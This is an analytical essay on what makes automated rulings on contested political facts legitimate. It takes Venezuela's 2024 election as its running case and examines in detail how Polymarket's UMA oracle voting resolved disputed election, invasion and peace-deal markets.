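# The legitimacy of automated rulings on disputed political facts

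## What makes a ruling on a disputed political fact legitimate?

Automated systems now answer questions of fact on which political camps disagree, such as who won an election, whether a war has ended or whether a politician's claim is false. One such question is who won Venezuela's presidential election of 28 July 2024. The National Electoral Council declared that President Nicolás Maduro had beaten Edmundo González by 51.2% to 44.2%, but published no results by polling station. The opposition posted copies of the voting machines' printed tally sheets from more than 80% of polling stations, which showed González with 67.1% and Maduro with 30.4%, according to the final report of the Carter Center, an American election-monitoring organisation, *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025).

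Editors, bettors, foreign ministries and others who need an answer to a disputed question of fact increasingly get it from an automated arbiter, a system whose output people treat as the answer. The system can be software, a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) or a rule-bound vote. Its answer is a ruling. A vote is only partly automated, since humans cast it, but fixed rules turn the count into a result and nobody has discretion afterwards.

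The arbiters in wide use are oracles, automated fact-checks and AI summaries. An oracle reports an outside event to a blockchain contract, a program that holds money and pays it out when a condition is met. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, use oracles to determine who gets paid. An automated fact-check attaches a verdict or correction to a person's statement. On the social network X, for instance, AI accounts can write corrections to posts, and human users then rate the corrections. An AI summary is what a chatbot or search engine writes when someone asks what happened.

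These systems differ in how much formal force their rulings carry. An oracle's ruling is binding because it determines who gets paid, even if the loser disagrees. A fact-check changes how a post looks to everyone who sees it, but readers can still reject it. A chatbot's summary can only persuade. Formal force is not the same as influence, since a chatbot's account of an election might well shape more opinions than any bet on the election. A system can also gain formal force without any change to its software. If the rules of a betting contract name a chatbot as the deciding source, the chatbot's summary becomes binding too.

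### The choices inside a factual question

A contested political fact is a question about what happened, or what is true, that political camps answer in opposing ways. Evidence usually settles only part of it, because the question has at least four layers and the camps can disagree at any of them.

The most basic disputes are over raw evidence, and better information can end them, at least among people willing to look. In Venezuela, for example, each voting machine printed a results sheet when the polls closed, and party agents collected copies. The government called the published sheets forgeries but offered no proof. The Carter Center reviewed the data, checked sheets online and several physical copies for the required security features, and concluded that the machines had printed them.

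Then someone has to choose which source to trust. Maduro won according to the electoral council and González won according to the tally sheets, so whoever writes the rule has more or less picked the president. (Traders in a prediction market on this election fell out over the same choice.) Calling in an outside referee tends to shift the argument to whether the referee can be trusted. The National Lawyers Guild, an American lawyers' association, accused the Carter Center of failing to show due care and suggested that its leadership had drifted to the right. When a panel of election experts from the United Nations (2024) criticised the council, Venezuela's foreign minister dismissed the panel's report as "a series of lies". The broadcaster VOA rated his statement false. That rating was probably correct, but the US government funds VOA, and the US secretary of state had already voiced "serious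 concerns" about the announced result the day after the vote, as GZERO Media's *Who actually won in Venezuela?* reported.

People who agree on every detail of an event can still disagree about what to call it. Suppose soldiers cross a border at night, seize one man and leave before dawn. Whether this was an "invasion" depends on what the word requires in scale, intent or the holding of territory, which video of the raid can't settle. "Permanent" is even harder to apply. If two governments sign a ceasefire that they call permanent and the shelling resumes nine days later, whether there was a permanent ceasefire depends on whether the word describes what they promised or what followed. Resolution criteria, the written rules for what counts as the event having happened and which sources to rely on, can fix a meaning in advance, but only for the cases their writer thought of.

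The last issue is the burden of proof, or who loses when the evidence is incomplete. The opposition's sheets covered 81.7% of polling stations. A strict judge might call González's victory unproven and let the official announcement stand. Another might hold that a council that has all the sheets and publishes none of them has forfeited the benefit of the doubt. For a judge willing to consider the opposition's sheets, the gap matters little here. If the missing stations were about as large as the others and every vote in them had gone to Maduro, González would still have led by nearly 12 points.

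An arbiter can be plainly wrong about the raw evidence. But it also has to choose which sources to trust, how to define the disputed terms, and which side bears the burden of proof. Those choices may be sensible or foolish, but no further fact will confirm them. When the losing side complains of bias, it is often objecting to one of them.

### Accuracy, trust and the right to rule

Accuracy is whether a ruling matches what happened. Trust is the expectation that the arbiter will be honest or right. Legitimacy concerns the arbiter's right to rule. A coin toss that happens to name the true winner is accurate, and a swindler may be widely trusted, but neither has a right to anyone's deference. A court can get a case wrong without losing its right to decide the next one. *Procedural Justice, Institutional Legitimacy*, an article on unpopular US Supreme Court decisions, quotes an older hypothesis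 that people who think a decision wrong, and even the judge unworthy, will go on accepting judgments if they regard the court as "generally impartial, just, and competent".

The United Nations panel on Venezuela's election did not review the vote totals, so it took no position on whether the result was accurate. It could still criticize the procedure, saying that announcing an outcome without publishing its details or giving candidates the tabulated results "has no precedent in contemporary democratic elections".

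Legitimacy has two senses. Normative legitimacy is whether an arbiter has the right to rule, judged by reasons. Perceived legitimacy is whether the people affected believe it has that right and accept rulings they dislike. The sociologist Max Weber considered only belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he held that a regime is legitimate when its participants have faith in it, whether from tradition, devotion to a leader or trust in legality. Researchers can measure such faith with a survey, but this definition leaves no room for people to be mistaken, so a good enough advertising campaign would make any arbiter legitimate. The political theorist David Beetham replied that power over people is legitimate because it "can be justified in terms of their beliefs", not simply because they believe in it.

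Beetham's test fits disputed facts rather well, since it requires reasons that the losing camp already accepts. Before Venezuela's vote, for example, every party that the Carter Center met accepted that the electronic voting system gave sufficient guarantees of an accurate count, and the printed sheets were part of that system. Someone defending a ruling based on the sheets could therefore point out that the council itself had run and audited the system. Maduro's supporters might still reject the ruling, which would then have a fair claim to normative legitimacy but little perceived legitimacy.

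The philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority offers probably the best case that accuracy alone could confer the right to rule. For Raz, an authority is normally justified over a person if that person would act better, by the reasons that already apply to them, by following the authority than by deciding alone. Raz was writing about directives, but the theory extends naturally to rulings on facts. A system that is right about elections 98 times in 100 would have some claim to authority over a person who, judging alone, is right 80 times. But that accuracy is hard to establish. A record on easy questions is weak evidence of accuracy on hard ones, and the camps disagree about which rulings on contested questions were right, so they cannot agree on how accurate the system is. Accuracy is a strong argument for an arbiter whose work both sides can already check, but otherwise it mostly persuades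 the people whom the rulings favor.

### Participation, results and what happens in between

Scholars of the European Union have faced a related problem for decades, because the EU has power, is remote from voters and has often justified itself by its results. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which rests on citizens' participation and governments' responsiveness to them, from output legitimacy, which rests on how well the resulting policies work. Schmidt (2012), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which rests on the quality of the policymaking process between input and output. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge that process by how accountable the decision-makers are and how transparent, inclusive and open the process is.

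For an arbiter of facts, input legitimacy depends on whether the people a ruling affects had any say over who rules and by what criteria. Output legitimacy depends on how often the rulings are right and how much damage the wrong ones do. Throughput legitimacy depends on whether an outsider can trace how a particular question led to a particular answer, submit evidence along the way and get an explanation at the end.

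Schmidt and Wood argue that excellent procedure cannot make up for bad results or absent participation, but bad procedure can discredit both. Process therefore differs from input and output, which many scholars assume can offset each other, so that good results excuse thin participation, or the reverse. The Venezuelan election closely followed this pattern. The pre-election audits were generally transparent, the machines were robust and voters turned out in large numbers. Then the council withheld the station results and cancelled three post-election audits, which in the Carter Center's judgement nullified the earlier logistical work. An automated arbiter may face the same asymmetry. One unexplained ruling on an important question could reduce its legitimacy by more than a long record of good rulings had added.

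Accountability also requires more than openness. Under the definition Schmidt and Wood adopt, the decision-maker provides information, others discuss it, and misconduct can bring sanctions. By that standard, if a system's operators publish all of its code and reasoning and nobody can overrule or penalise it, the system is transparent but unaccountable.

### Why a loser might accept a ruling

The psychologist Tom Tyler has studied for decades why people accept decisions that hurt them, and his central finding is that they are more willing to do so when they think the procedure was fair. In his data on Californians who had recently been to court, the perceived fairness of the procedure was by far the strongest predictor of willing acceptance (a standardised coefficient of 0.68, where zero means no relationship), while getting a favourable outcome predicted very little (−0.11). Tyler's *What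 Is Procedural Justice?* (1988) examines what people count as fair. They want a lack of bias, a chance to get errors corrected, and an opportunity to tell their side before the decision and see that somebody considered it.

It is uncertain how far this applies to automated rulings on politics. Unlike a litigant who speaks before a judge, a voter whose candidate an oracle declares the loser has typically taken no part in the proceedings and met nobody involved. Procedure also seems to affect acceptance less when a decision applies to a whole public at once. In experiments with policy decisions, getting the preferred outcome mattered about twice as much for acceptance as how the decision was made, and people who disliked the outcome tended to rate the same procedure as less fair. A fair process may still build confidence over many rulings, but it would be optimistic to expect it to win acceptance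 for a single bitter one.

Scholars of elections use the term losers' consent for a defeated side's willingness to accept the outcome and the procedure that produced it. Christopher Anderson and four colleagues published a book on the idea in 2005, comparing winners and losers in 18 old democracies and 15 post-Communist countries, according to *Losers' Consent*, a project page of the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Winners generally think better of the political system than losers do, but a disgruntled loser can still consent. Outright refusal is more dangerous. *Political Parties and Loser's Consent in American Politics* counts a sitting president's refusal to accept defeat, such as Donald Trump's on 6 January 2021, among the most severe tests a democracy can face.

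González's supporters also refused to accept the official result of Venezuela's election of 28 July 2024, and they had tally sheets showing that he had won. Losers' consent therefore can't be the only aim, because a side that actually won has no obligation to accept a false count. Election losers also have a reason to consent that losers of a factual ruling lack, which is that they may win the next election. But the arbiter will rule on other disputes, and a losing camp's best reason to tolerate it may be having seen the arbiter rule against the other camp.

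### Arendt's worry about truth in politics

*Truth and Politics* (2014 reprint), a 1967 essay by the philosopher Hannah Arendt, raises a difficulty that better procedure does not remove. Arendt holds that politics consists of debate among people who take each other's standpoints into account, and that factual truth shuts this debate down. Once people perceive a statement as true, it is "beyond agreement, dispute, opinion, or consent". From the viewpoint of politics, truth is therefore despotic, even when the fact is plain. Arendt's example is that German troops crossed the Belgian frontier on the night of 4 August 1914. Historians can keep arguing about who was guilty of causing the war, but the French statesman Clemenceau supposedly remarked that they will not say Belgium invaded Germany.

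Arendt still defends facts as the ground that politics needs and must not try to alter, and she warns that liars like to pass off falsehoods as mere opinions. But facts depend on witnesses and documents. When witnesses conflict, there is no higher authority to appeal to, only more witnesses, and the matter is usually settled by a majority, which may be a majority of false witnesses. The builders of automated arbiters are in effect offering that missing higher authority, but some of their systems also decide by majority vote.

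The four layers make the worry clearer. The fact that troops crossed a border compels assent by itself, but the claim that a raid of a few hours was an "invasion" does not, because somebody had to decide what the word covers. A yes-or-no ruling presents both in the same form, so it gives choices about sources or definitions a finality that only the evidence justifies. Arendt found some protection in courts and universities, which the political realm sets up and protects even though it may not welcome their findings. They are impartial because they stand outside the political contest. It is far from clear that a company's language model, or a vote among investors, stands outside it in that sense.

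### Four questions for any arbiter

Four practical questions follow, and they apply to human arbiters as much as to automated ones. Venezuela's council makes a convenient trial.

A ruling's legitimacy depends partly on who appointed the arbiter. Venezuela's constitution makes its National Electoral Council independent, but the council's five members took office in August 2023 after their predecessors had left with five years of their term remaining, and most of the people the Carter Center consulted saw nearly all the new members as linked to the government. An automated arbiter may be appointed by a line in the terms of service, or not appointed at all, as when people ask a chatbot because it is already on their phone.

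A ruling's legitimacy depends partly on who can check it. The voting machines left a record that anybody could have added up, but the council withheld its own copy. A demanding test is whether a hostile outsider could retrace the ruling from the same evidence, including the choice of source, the definitions and the burden of proof.

An appeal is worth having only if it is open to the loser, affordable, and heard by someone other than the original decider. The existence of a higher body is not enough. In Venezuela, Maduro, the declared winner, took the election result to the Supreme Court. The court announced that a forensic examination had confirmed his victory, but no opposition or independent observers were present and no evidence was made public.

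Legitimacy also depends on who bears the consequences of errors. When an oracle gets an election wrong, the bettors who were right lose their stakes. When a summary gets it wrong, the error may harm a candidate, or voters who never consulted the system or consented to its use. If the people who run an arbiter lose nothing when it rules wrongly, they have little reason beyond reputation to prevent more errors.

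## How does a prediction market decide what happened?

An event contract is a bet that pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. On Polymarket, a blockchain-based prediction market, traders buy and sell Yes and No tokens on questions such as whether two governments will sign a treaty by a given date. After the ruling, each winning token pays $1 and each losing token is worthless, so a Yes token that sells for 60 cents implies that traders see about a 60% chance. Trading can go on for months without anyone knowing the answer, but the market can't pay out until an oracle supplies it. The oracle step is separate from pricing and trading, so a market can forecast well and still produce a bad ruling. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) treat that step as its own module in their review of decentralised prediction market designs going back to 2011.

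Every Polymarket question has resolution criteria that specify a source, an end date and how to handle some edge cases. These criteria settle most questions without argument. The procedure below matters for the rest, which include many political ones.

### From a deposit to a vote

Polymarket sends most of its questions, other than bets on price movements, to UMA, a blockchain project with its own tradable token. UMA runs an optimistic oracle, which accepts a proposed answer unless someone pays a deposit to challenge it.

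According to Polymarket, a proposer picks the winning outcome and puts up a deposit, typically $750. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to challenge the proposal by putting up the same amount. If nobody does, the proposal becomes the ruling, and the proposer gets the deposit back with a small reward. If someone does, somebody makes a new proposal under the same rules. UMA explains that this keeps one person's mistake from holding up the market. If someone challenges the second proposal too, UMA's token holders debate the question for a day or two on the chat service Discord, then vote over about two more days. A disputed market takes four to six days in all.

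The deposits discourage careless proposals and frivolous challenges, but they are small. A successful challenger receives half of the proposer's deposit, so a challenger who deposits $750 stands to win $375 and should be more than two-thirds sure of being right. Someone with a large bet on the question, say $100,000, has a much stronger reason to challenge, whether or not the proposal is wrong, because risking another $750 gets the question a second hearing.

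The final stage is a vote weighted by the number of tokens each voter holds. Voters must first stake their tokens by locking them in UMA's contract. According to UMA's *FAQs*, they then have 24 hours to submit a sealed vote and another 24 to reveal it. Voters must use at least 5 million tokens in total, and holders of 65% of all staked tokens must choose the same answer. Otherwise, the vote rolls over into the next round. Anyone who chose the losing answer or missed the vote loses 0.1% of their stake, and those who chose the winning answer share the lost tokens.

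### Why voters might tell the truth

UMA defends this system using the idea of a Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. A Schelling point is an answer that people converge on without conferring, because each expects the others to pick it. For example, two friends who lose each other in a railway station might both head for the big clock. UMA argues that its voters, who can't see one another's sealed votes, will converge on the truth because it is the answer they most expect others to pick.

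UMA's system pays voters for agreeing with each other. UMA advises voters that the correct vote is whatever the consensus of voters chose. Voting for the truth therefore pays if all the voters expect the others to do the same. But if they all expect the others to vote for a falsehood, voting for it pays just as well and an honest voter is fined, so either pattern can sustain itself.

It's hard to see how voters would start settling on a false answer about a football score. It's much easier to see with a question like whether a raid was an "invasion", where the evidence doesn't settle which definition to use and there may be no obvious answer that voters expect others to choose. They then need some other clue to how the majority will vote, such as the known views of the largest holders.

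UMA voters cast secret votes but debate openly, so they can get clues about how others will vote. *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) follows a market on whether Donald Trump had spoken to Xi Jinping in March. With no fresh news, the odds of Yes climbed to 96.5%, apparently because a voter with roughly 10% of the vote had announced a Yes on Discord. Polymarket then published a clarification that pointed to No, dozens of voters switched, and No won. The clarification may have persuaded them, or they may have switched because they expected it to persuade everyone else. UMA's incentives reward both motives equally, so an outsider can't tell from the result why they switched.

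Polymarket's rules allow such clarifications in rare cases, as long as they don't change a question's fundamental intent. In practice, this lets the platform strongly influence a vote it has no formal part in.

### When a false vote pays

In a hypothetical example, a voter has $1 million of staked tokens, so the 0.1% penalty is $1,000. The true answer is "Yes", but the voter also holds "No" tokens that will pay $100,000 if the market resolves to "No" and nothing if it resolves to "Yes".

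| What the other votes lead to | Voter votes Yes (true) | Voter votes No (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes wins either way | $0 | −$1,000 |
| No wins either way | $99,000 | $100,000 |
| This voter decides the result | $0 | $100,000 |

Call the chance that this voter decides the result *p*, the chance that Yes wins either way *q*, and the chance that No wins either way *r*. Compared with a true vote, a false one gains $100,000 in the deciding case, gains $1,000 when No was going to win anyway, and loses $1,000 when Yes was. It therefore pays on average when

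100,000*p* + 1,000*r* > 1,000*q*.

If No cannot win without this voter, *r* is zero and the false vote pays once *p* exceeds 1/101, or just under 1%. That is a low threshold for a holder this large. At the May 2026 price of about 51 cents, $1 million buys nearly 2 million tokens. A mid-2026 snapshot of Betmoar's *UMA Disputed Markets Dashboard* showed a total stake of 19.8 million, so the voter would control about a tenth of it.

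In the second row of the table, where No wins, the voter who told the truth pays the penalty and the voter who lied doesn't, because UMA's contract has no measure of a wrong vote other than the count itself. A liar in the majority also earns a little, since under the formula in UMA's *DVM 2.0* the winners divide the penalties in proportion to their stakes. If $8 million of stake votes No and the other $2 million votes Yes or stays away, the penalties come to $2,000, and a No voter with $1 million collects $250 of that. Even a voter with no bet might therefore vote falsely. Without the $100,000, a false vote is more profitable than a true one whenever *r* is larger than *q*, that is, whenever the voter thinks the falsehood is more likely to win.

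UMA's main deterrent is the value of its token rather than the penalty. UMA expects that value to collapse if voters corrupt a ruling, and stakers must wait seven days to withdraw their tokens. In the example, a 10% fall in the token's price would cost the voter $100,000 and wipe out the gain from the bet. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* concedes that the assumption of a fall to zero is "probably not entirely true", since an attacker could likely still sell the tokens for something.

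The deterrent is also weaker for contested political facts than for plain ones, because the token's price falls only if people recognise the ruling as false. A vote that the wrong team won the Super Bowl would presumably do great damage to the price. A dubious ruling on whether a ceasefire was "permanent" would look corrupt to one camp but correct to the other, so the price might hardly move.

The token's low price also makes control cheaper to buy. In older documentation, UMA promised that 51% of the tokens would always cost more than an attacker could earn by corrupting the oracle. By May 2026, Devor reported, the token had fallen 98% from its 2021 peak and all the tokens together were worth roughly $46 million. The following month a single disputed market, on a peace deal with Iran, stood at $345 million, according to Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because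 nobody can agree*. (That figure probably counts all trading, so the sum that hung on the ruling would have been smaller.)

UMA tells users that an attacker would need 65% of all tokens, but the voting threshold counts only staked ones. With 19.8 million tokens staked, an outsider who bought and staked about 37 million more would hold 65% of the new total. At 51 cents each, those tokens would cost about $19 million. The real cost would be much higher, because buying some 40% of the supply would drive up the price. But large existing holders already have many of the tokens they would need.

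### Who casts the votes

Several news organisations have used public blockchain records to try to compare UMA's voters with Polymarket's bettors. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal found in May 2026 that at least 60% of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts. The ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes, and in roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome.

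CoinMarketCap's *Latest UMA (UMA) News Update* attributes a similar count to Bloomberg, with nine wallets controlling half the voting power. Betmoar's snapshot, taken during voting, showed that 17 of 332 voters accounted for 93.8% of the tokens committed by then. These are counts of wallets, and one person can own several, so control may be more concentrated than they suggest.

Devor and colleagues at Barron's got a much higher figure for conflicts of interest than the Journal's one in five. They randomly sampled 50 Polymarket questions that UMA votes had settled over a recent four-month period, and found voters with active bets on 36 of them (72%). Sampling error can't explain the gap, because 36 out of 50 implies a true rate between about 58% and 83%.

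The two analyses must have counted different things or covered different periods. The most likely difference is how they matched voters to bettors. People can stake tokens from one wallet and bet from another, so an analyst has to decide how much evidence is enough to treat two wallets as one person, and a stricter rule yields fewer conflicts. The number of disputes has also grown quickly, and the mix of voters may have changed with it. Neither method would catch a careful trader who keeps the two wallets entirely separate.

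Both figures may also sound worse than they are, since each counts disputes with at least one interested voter. If 332 people vote in a dispute and each has a 1 in 250 chance of holding a bet on it, about 74% of disputes would include an interested voter, even though 99.6% of voters had no stake. How much weight the interested voters carry matters more, and neither figure measures that.

In all 36 cases, the voters who had bet on the outcome voted the way they had bet. Either corruption or sincerity could explain this, since someone who bet on Yes presumably believed the answer was Yes.

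### The case for interested voters

Hart Lambur, UMA's founder, told Barron's that the conflicted votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". If that's right, it answers the charge of vote-buying well, but it answers the worry about influence less well. A large holder who announces a vote on Discord can sway other voters, and subtracting the holder's own tokens from the count doesn't remove that effect.

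Polymarket says that only 0.21% of its markets triggered a UMA vote over the previous twelve months. But the site runs many markets that leave little to dispute, such as bets on five-minute moves in crypto prices. These presumably lower the overall rate, and the rate for geopolitical questions is probably far higher. The number of votes rose from fewer than 120 in March 2025 to 354 in March 2026. Chepkova put the number of disputed markets in 2026 at more than 1,150 by mid-May, already more than in all of 2025.

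A prominent voter known as Scout, whom the voting group UMA.rocks had removed over allegations of market manipulation, offered a bolder defence. Scout told the Journal that the alternative to traders with a conflict of interest was "morons with no conflict of interest". Scout also admitted to regularly voting on markets while holding positions in them.

Working out whether an obscure clause in a ceasefire meets a market's criteria takes hours. People with money on the answer will put in those hours, but voters without bets gain little from doing so. UMA pays stakers about 17% a year in new tokens, but one voter who commented on *UMA Emissions Reduction #3*, a proposal to cut that pay, complained of a principal "down 66% annually". Losses that steep may well drive out disinterested voters and leave those who have another reason to hold the token.

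Still, informed people can share what they know without being the judges. A court lets interested parties give evidence but has someone else decide. UMA already has a place for evidence in its Discord debate, so a trader could make their whole case there and then abstain from the vote. But UMA currently fines voters 0.1% of their stake for abstaining, the same as for a wrong vote.

### Who may propose an answer

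Since so few markets reach a vote, whoever proposes a market's answer almost always settles it. Until August 2025, anybody could propose an answer. Many proposals came too early or from inexperienced users, who lost their deposits and delayed markets by up to four days. Two proposers lost a combined $32,250 in one episode, according to PolymarketGuide's *Securing the Oracle*.

Poettcker (2025), in *UMIP-189*, put a new version of the oracle to UMA's token holders, one that lets Polymarket set the deposit, the challenge period and the list of permitted proposers. Changes to the contract's code need signatures from both Polymarket and Risk Labs, the company behind UMA. The token holders approved it on 6 August 2025. The first list had 37 addresses, which belonged to employees of the two companies and to users with more than 20 proposals and over 95% accuracy, as The Block's *UMA's oracle update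 to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reported. (Polymarket's guide still tells traders that anyone can propose.)

Critics called this change centralisation and said clearer market rules would do more good. The change probably does reduce simple errors, and anyone may still challenge a proposal. But the list rewards accuracy as measured against past rulings, so a proposer who often disagreed with the majority of voters would struggle to qualify. The pool was also narrow before the change. According to PolymarketGuide's *All Precedents*, until July 2025 a small group of UMA community members had disproportionate influence over how outcomes were interpreted.

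Risk Labs has since gained some discretion over how long the challenge period lasts. When its automated review system flags a proposal, such as one on a complex or subjective geopolitical question, the period stays open until the company's review team ends it. This gives objectors more time on the questions that need it, but it also lets a company set the deadline.

### Does Protocol V2 change who rules?

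By autumn 2026 Polymarket was running a newer set of contracts, Protocol V2, alongside the old ones. According to Polymarket, a central contract receives results from separate reporter modules and passes the final one to the market. Polymarket's *Get resolution state* lists three kinds of reporter: UMA, the data network Chainlink, and an "EOA", an ordinary blockchain wallet controlled by a private key. Chainlink settles bets on price movements by comparing two average prices, so these bets need no vote.

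UMA's token holders remain the default judges of disputed political questions. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), a security review of the link between UMA and the new contracts, describes the same process of proposal, challenge and vote. It also mentions that a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can set a result. This power could be used to settle a stuck market, and OpenZeppelin found a flaw, since fixed, that would have made it the only way to settle some markets. It could also let Polymarket overrule the vote, depending on when the company allows itself to use it. OpenZeppelin assumed that everyone with special permissions would act honestly, so the audit offers no assurance that they will.

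Polymarket doesn't regard UMA's voters as infallible. It once declared that UMA "got this resolution wrong" and refunded traders.

### Kalshi and the source of authority

Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, rules on its own markets and has the final say. It's an exchange registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. A spokesperson told Barron's that Kalshi tries to prevent disputes by writing contracts that cover "all possible event scenarios". No contract can cover every scenario, so Kalshi's staff have to interpret the wording when an unforeseen case arises, just as UMA's voters do.

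Kalshi's authority comes from its contract with its traders and from its registration, which makes it answerable to a public body. A UMA voter's authority comes from buying tokens, which requires nobody's approval. The vote as a whole has authority over a market because Polymarket chose UMA and traders accepted its rules when they placed their bets. In the much more common case where nobody challenges a proposal, the ruling comes from someone Polymarket and Risk Labs put on a list.

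Polymarket had a legal reason as well as a practical one for letting outsiders settle disputes. Chepkova writes that when it moved to UMA in 2022, this strengthened its argument that it was a decentralised offshore platform beyond the CFTC's jurisdiction. Its newer American platform doesn't use UMA. Polymarket defends the vote as more transparent than a "single centralized decision maker", and outsiders can study the votes more easily than a decision made inside an exchange. Barron's, for example, could count voters with a stake in the outcome because the blockchain records were public.

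It's less clear what a trader can do with that knowledge. A trader who thinks Kalshi ruled dishonestly knows which company to blame and can complain to its regulator. If a UMA vote seems dishonest, the trader can see every wallet that took part but can't tell who owns most of them.

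## What happened when oracles ruled on elections, wars and peace deals?

Polymarket's contract on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election could be settled using either of two sources, which ended up naming different winners. The primary source was "official information from Venezuela", but "a consensus of credible reporting" would also suffice. Whoever drafted the contract presumably expected journalists and the electoral council to agree.

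Venezuela's electoral council declared Maduro the winner of the presidential election, while the opposition's tally sheets pointed to González. After the council's announcement, Maduro's price on Polymarket rose to about 95 cents, according to Rekt News' *Hedging Bets*, an anonymous account of the dispute. Polymarket then posted that tens of thousands of Venezuelans had come to it for "accurate, real-time truth" about who would win. The market's initial answer was Maduro, as CriptoNoticias reported, but it was disputed. About a week later, with roughly $6.1 million bet, the market paid out on González.

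Maduro's backers relied on the word "primary". An official result existed, so in their view it didn't matter what reporters thought. González's backers relied on "also suffice", which seems to make credible reporting enough by itself. Both readings are reasonable. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful*, a blog post written during the dispute, calls Maduro's victory almost certainly faked but still leans towards paying his backers because of the word "primary".

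The tally sheets suggest that the oracle was right about who won the election. It's less clear that it applied the terms of the contract correctly, and those terms were what traders had paid for. Ruling for either candidate also meant taking a political side. Paying out on Maduro would have meant accepting the word of a council that was hiding its own records, while paying out on González meant trusting the opposition's documents, and the outsiders who believed them, over the state's electoral authority. Waiting wasn't neutral either. The rules said the Maduro contract would resolve to "No" if the result wasn't known by 31 December, but someone would then have had to rule that a result the council had announced was unknown.

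Two other forecasting sites resolved their questions in Maduro's favor. Manifold's question was about whom the council would declare the winner, so the result didn't show that he had won the most votes. Metaculus's question allowed official results "or other credible sources", which is nearly as ambiguous as Polymarket's wording. A president in Maduro's position could have cited either site as proof that he had won, and few people would have checked what the question was.

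### Zelensky's suit

In 2025, Polymarket traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He had worn military fatigues throughout the war to show solidarity with Ukrainian soldiers. In February, a correspondent for a conservative American network had scolded him for it during a meeting with Donald Trump, so the question was politically charged. Traders on the "Yes" side said the test was whether credible media reported that he had worn a suit.

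Zelensky came to a NATO summit in The Hague on 24 June in a black blazer, a collared shirt and suit trousers. Most outlets covering his appearance said he wore a suit, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute*. The initial answer on Polymarket was "Yes", but after nine days and several disputes, UMA's voters settled the market as "No".

Those who favoured "No" pointed out that the jacket was more stylised than an ordinary one and that he wore no tie. They also cited UMA's ruling in May that a similar outfit wasn't a suit, which gave traders who knew of it good reason to expect the same again. But that ruling couldn't change what newspapers wrote in June. Calvin Hamilton, a member of UMA's community, argued that the criteria "ask if the media believes it is a suit", whatever voters might think.

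The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reported that one trader called the result "the biggest scam in Polymarket history" and accused UMA's large holders of manipulation. Hart Lambur, UMA's co-founder, said there was no evidence of manipulation. A menswear expert told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people wouldn't think of it as one.

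Traders had bet about $14 million when DL News first covered the argument, and the total later reached $242 million. If both figures cover the same contract, well over 90% of the trading took place after photographs of Zelensky in the outfit were public. By then people were mostly betting on how UMA would vote.

### The capture of Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, at their home in Caracas. Polymarket had contracts on whether the United States would "invade" Venezuela by various dates, with more than $10.5 million traded. A "Yes" ruling required a "military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela", as determined by a consensus of credible sources.

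Traders agreed that the raid had happened but disagreed about its purpose. Trump had said that the United States would "run" Venezuela, and traders holding "Yes" took this as plainly stating his intent to establish control. Polymarket rejected that reading in a note added to the contract, reasoning that Trump had also referred to continuing talks with the Venezuelan government, so the remark alone didn't turn a "snatch-and-extract mission" into an invasion.

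Polymarket's reading fits the contract fairly well, since soldiers who seize a man and leave don't control any territory. But the definition depended on intent, and the president's words were about the best evidence of intent available. The company discounted them in a note, which more or less decided the question before any vote. Brow collected traders' reactions in *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as 'No'*. One wrote that Polymarket was redefining words "at will, detached from any recognized meaning", and another suggested a class action.

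### The "permanent peace deal" with Iran

The largest dispute was over contracts on whether the United States and Iran would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by various dates. Trading across all the dates had passed $345 million when the dispute began in mid-June 2026 and eventually reached $479 million. To count, an agreement had to "explicitly indicate" that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). Temporary agreements did not count.

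Both governments announced a deal on the weekend before 15 June, the most heavily disputed deadline. Trump wrote on 14 June that it was "now complete", and Iran's Supreme National Security Council confirmed that the two countries had finalised a memorandum of understanding. In it, they declared an "immediate and permanent" end to military operations but committed to negotiating a final agreement within 60 days. Trump signed the memorandum on 17 June and told reporters the same day that it was a memorandum of understanding, and that if he didn't like it, "we'll go back to shooting at them".

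More than 99% of the voting power had backed "Yes" by that morning, and the market settled that way. Supporters could cite the word "permanent" and announcements from both capitals, while critics could point to the 60-day deadline, unresolved questions about Iran's nuclear programme and sanctions, and Trump's own description.

Some of the losers blamed large token holders. Omer Aganihu, who lost about $2,300, analysed the vote and found that seven of the 565 voters held 50.3% of the voting power and all voted "Yes", as Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket's Iran deal ruling* reported. That concentration is worrying in general, but it probably didn't determine this result. If the final split stayed near 99%, the other half of the voting power also favoured "Yes", by about 98 to 2. (Smaller voters may have followed the big ones, of course, which the count can't show.)

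The losers had a better argument about the date. According to Ynetnews, the 15 June contract required either an official signing or announcements by both governments that they had signed. CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?*, another English version of the same Israeli investigation, describes the second route more loosely, as "unequivocal public confirmation by both governments". The statements of 14 June might just meet the looser version, but they don't meet the stricter one, because a "complete" deal isn't a signed one. The meaning of "permanent" was open to dispute, but a signature on 17 June plainly missed the 15 June deadline by two days. The contracts with later deadlines didn't have this problem.

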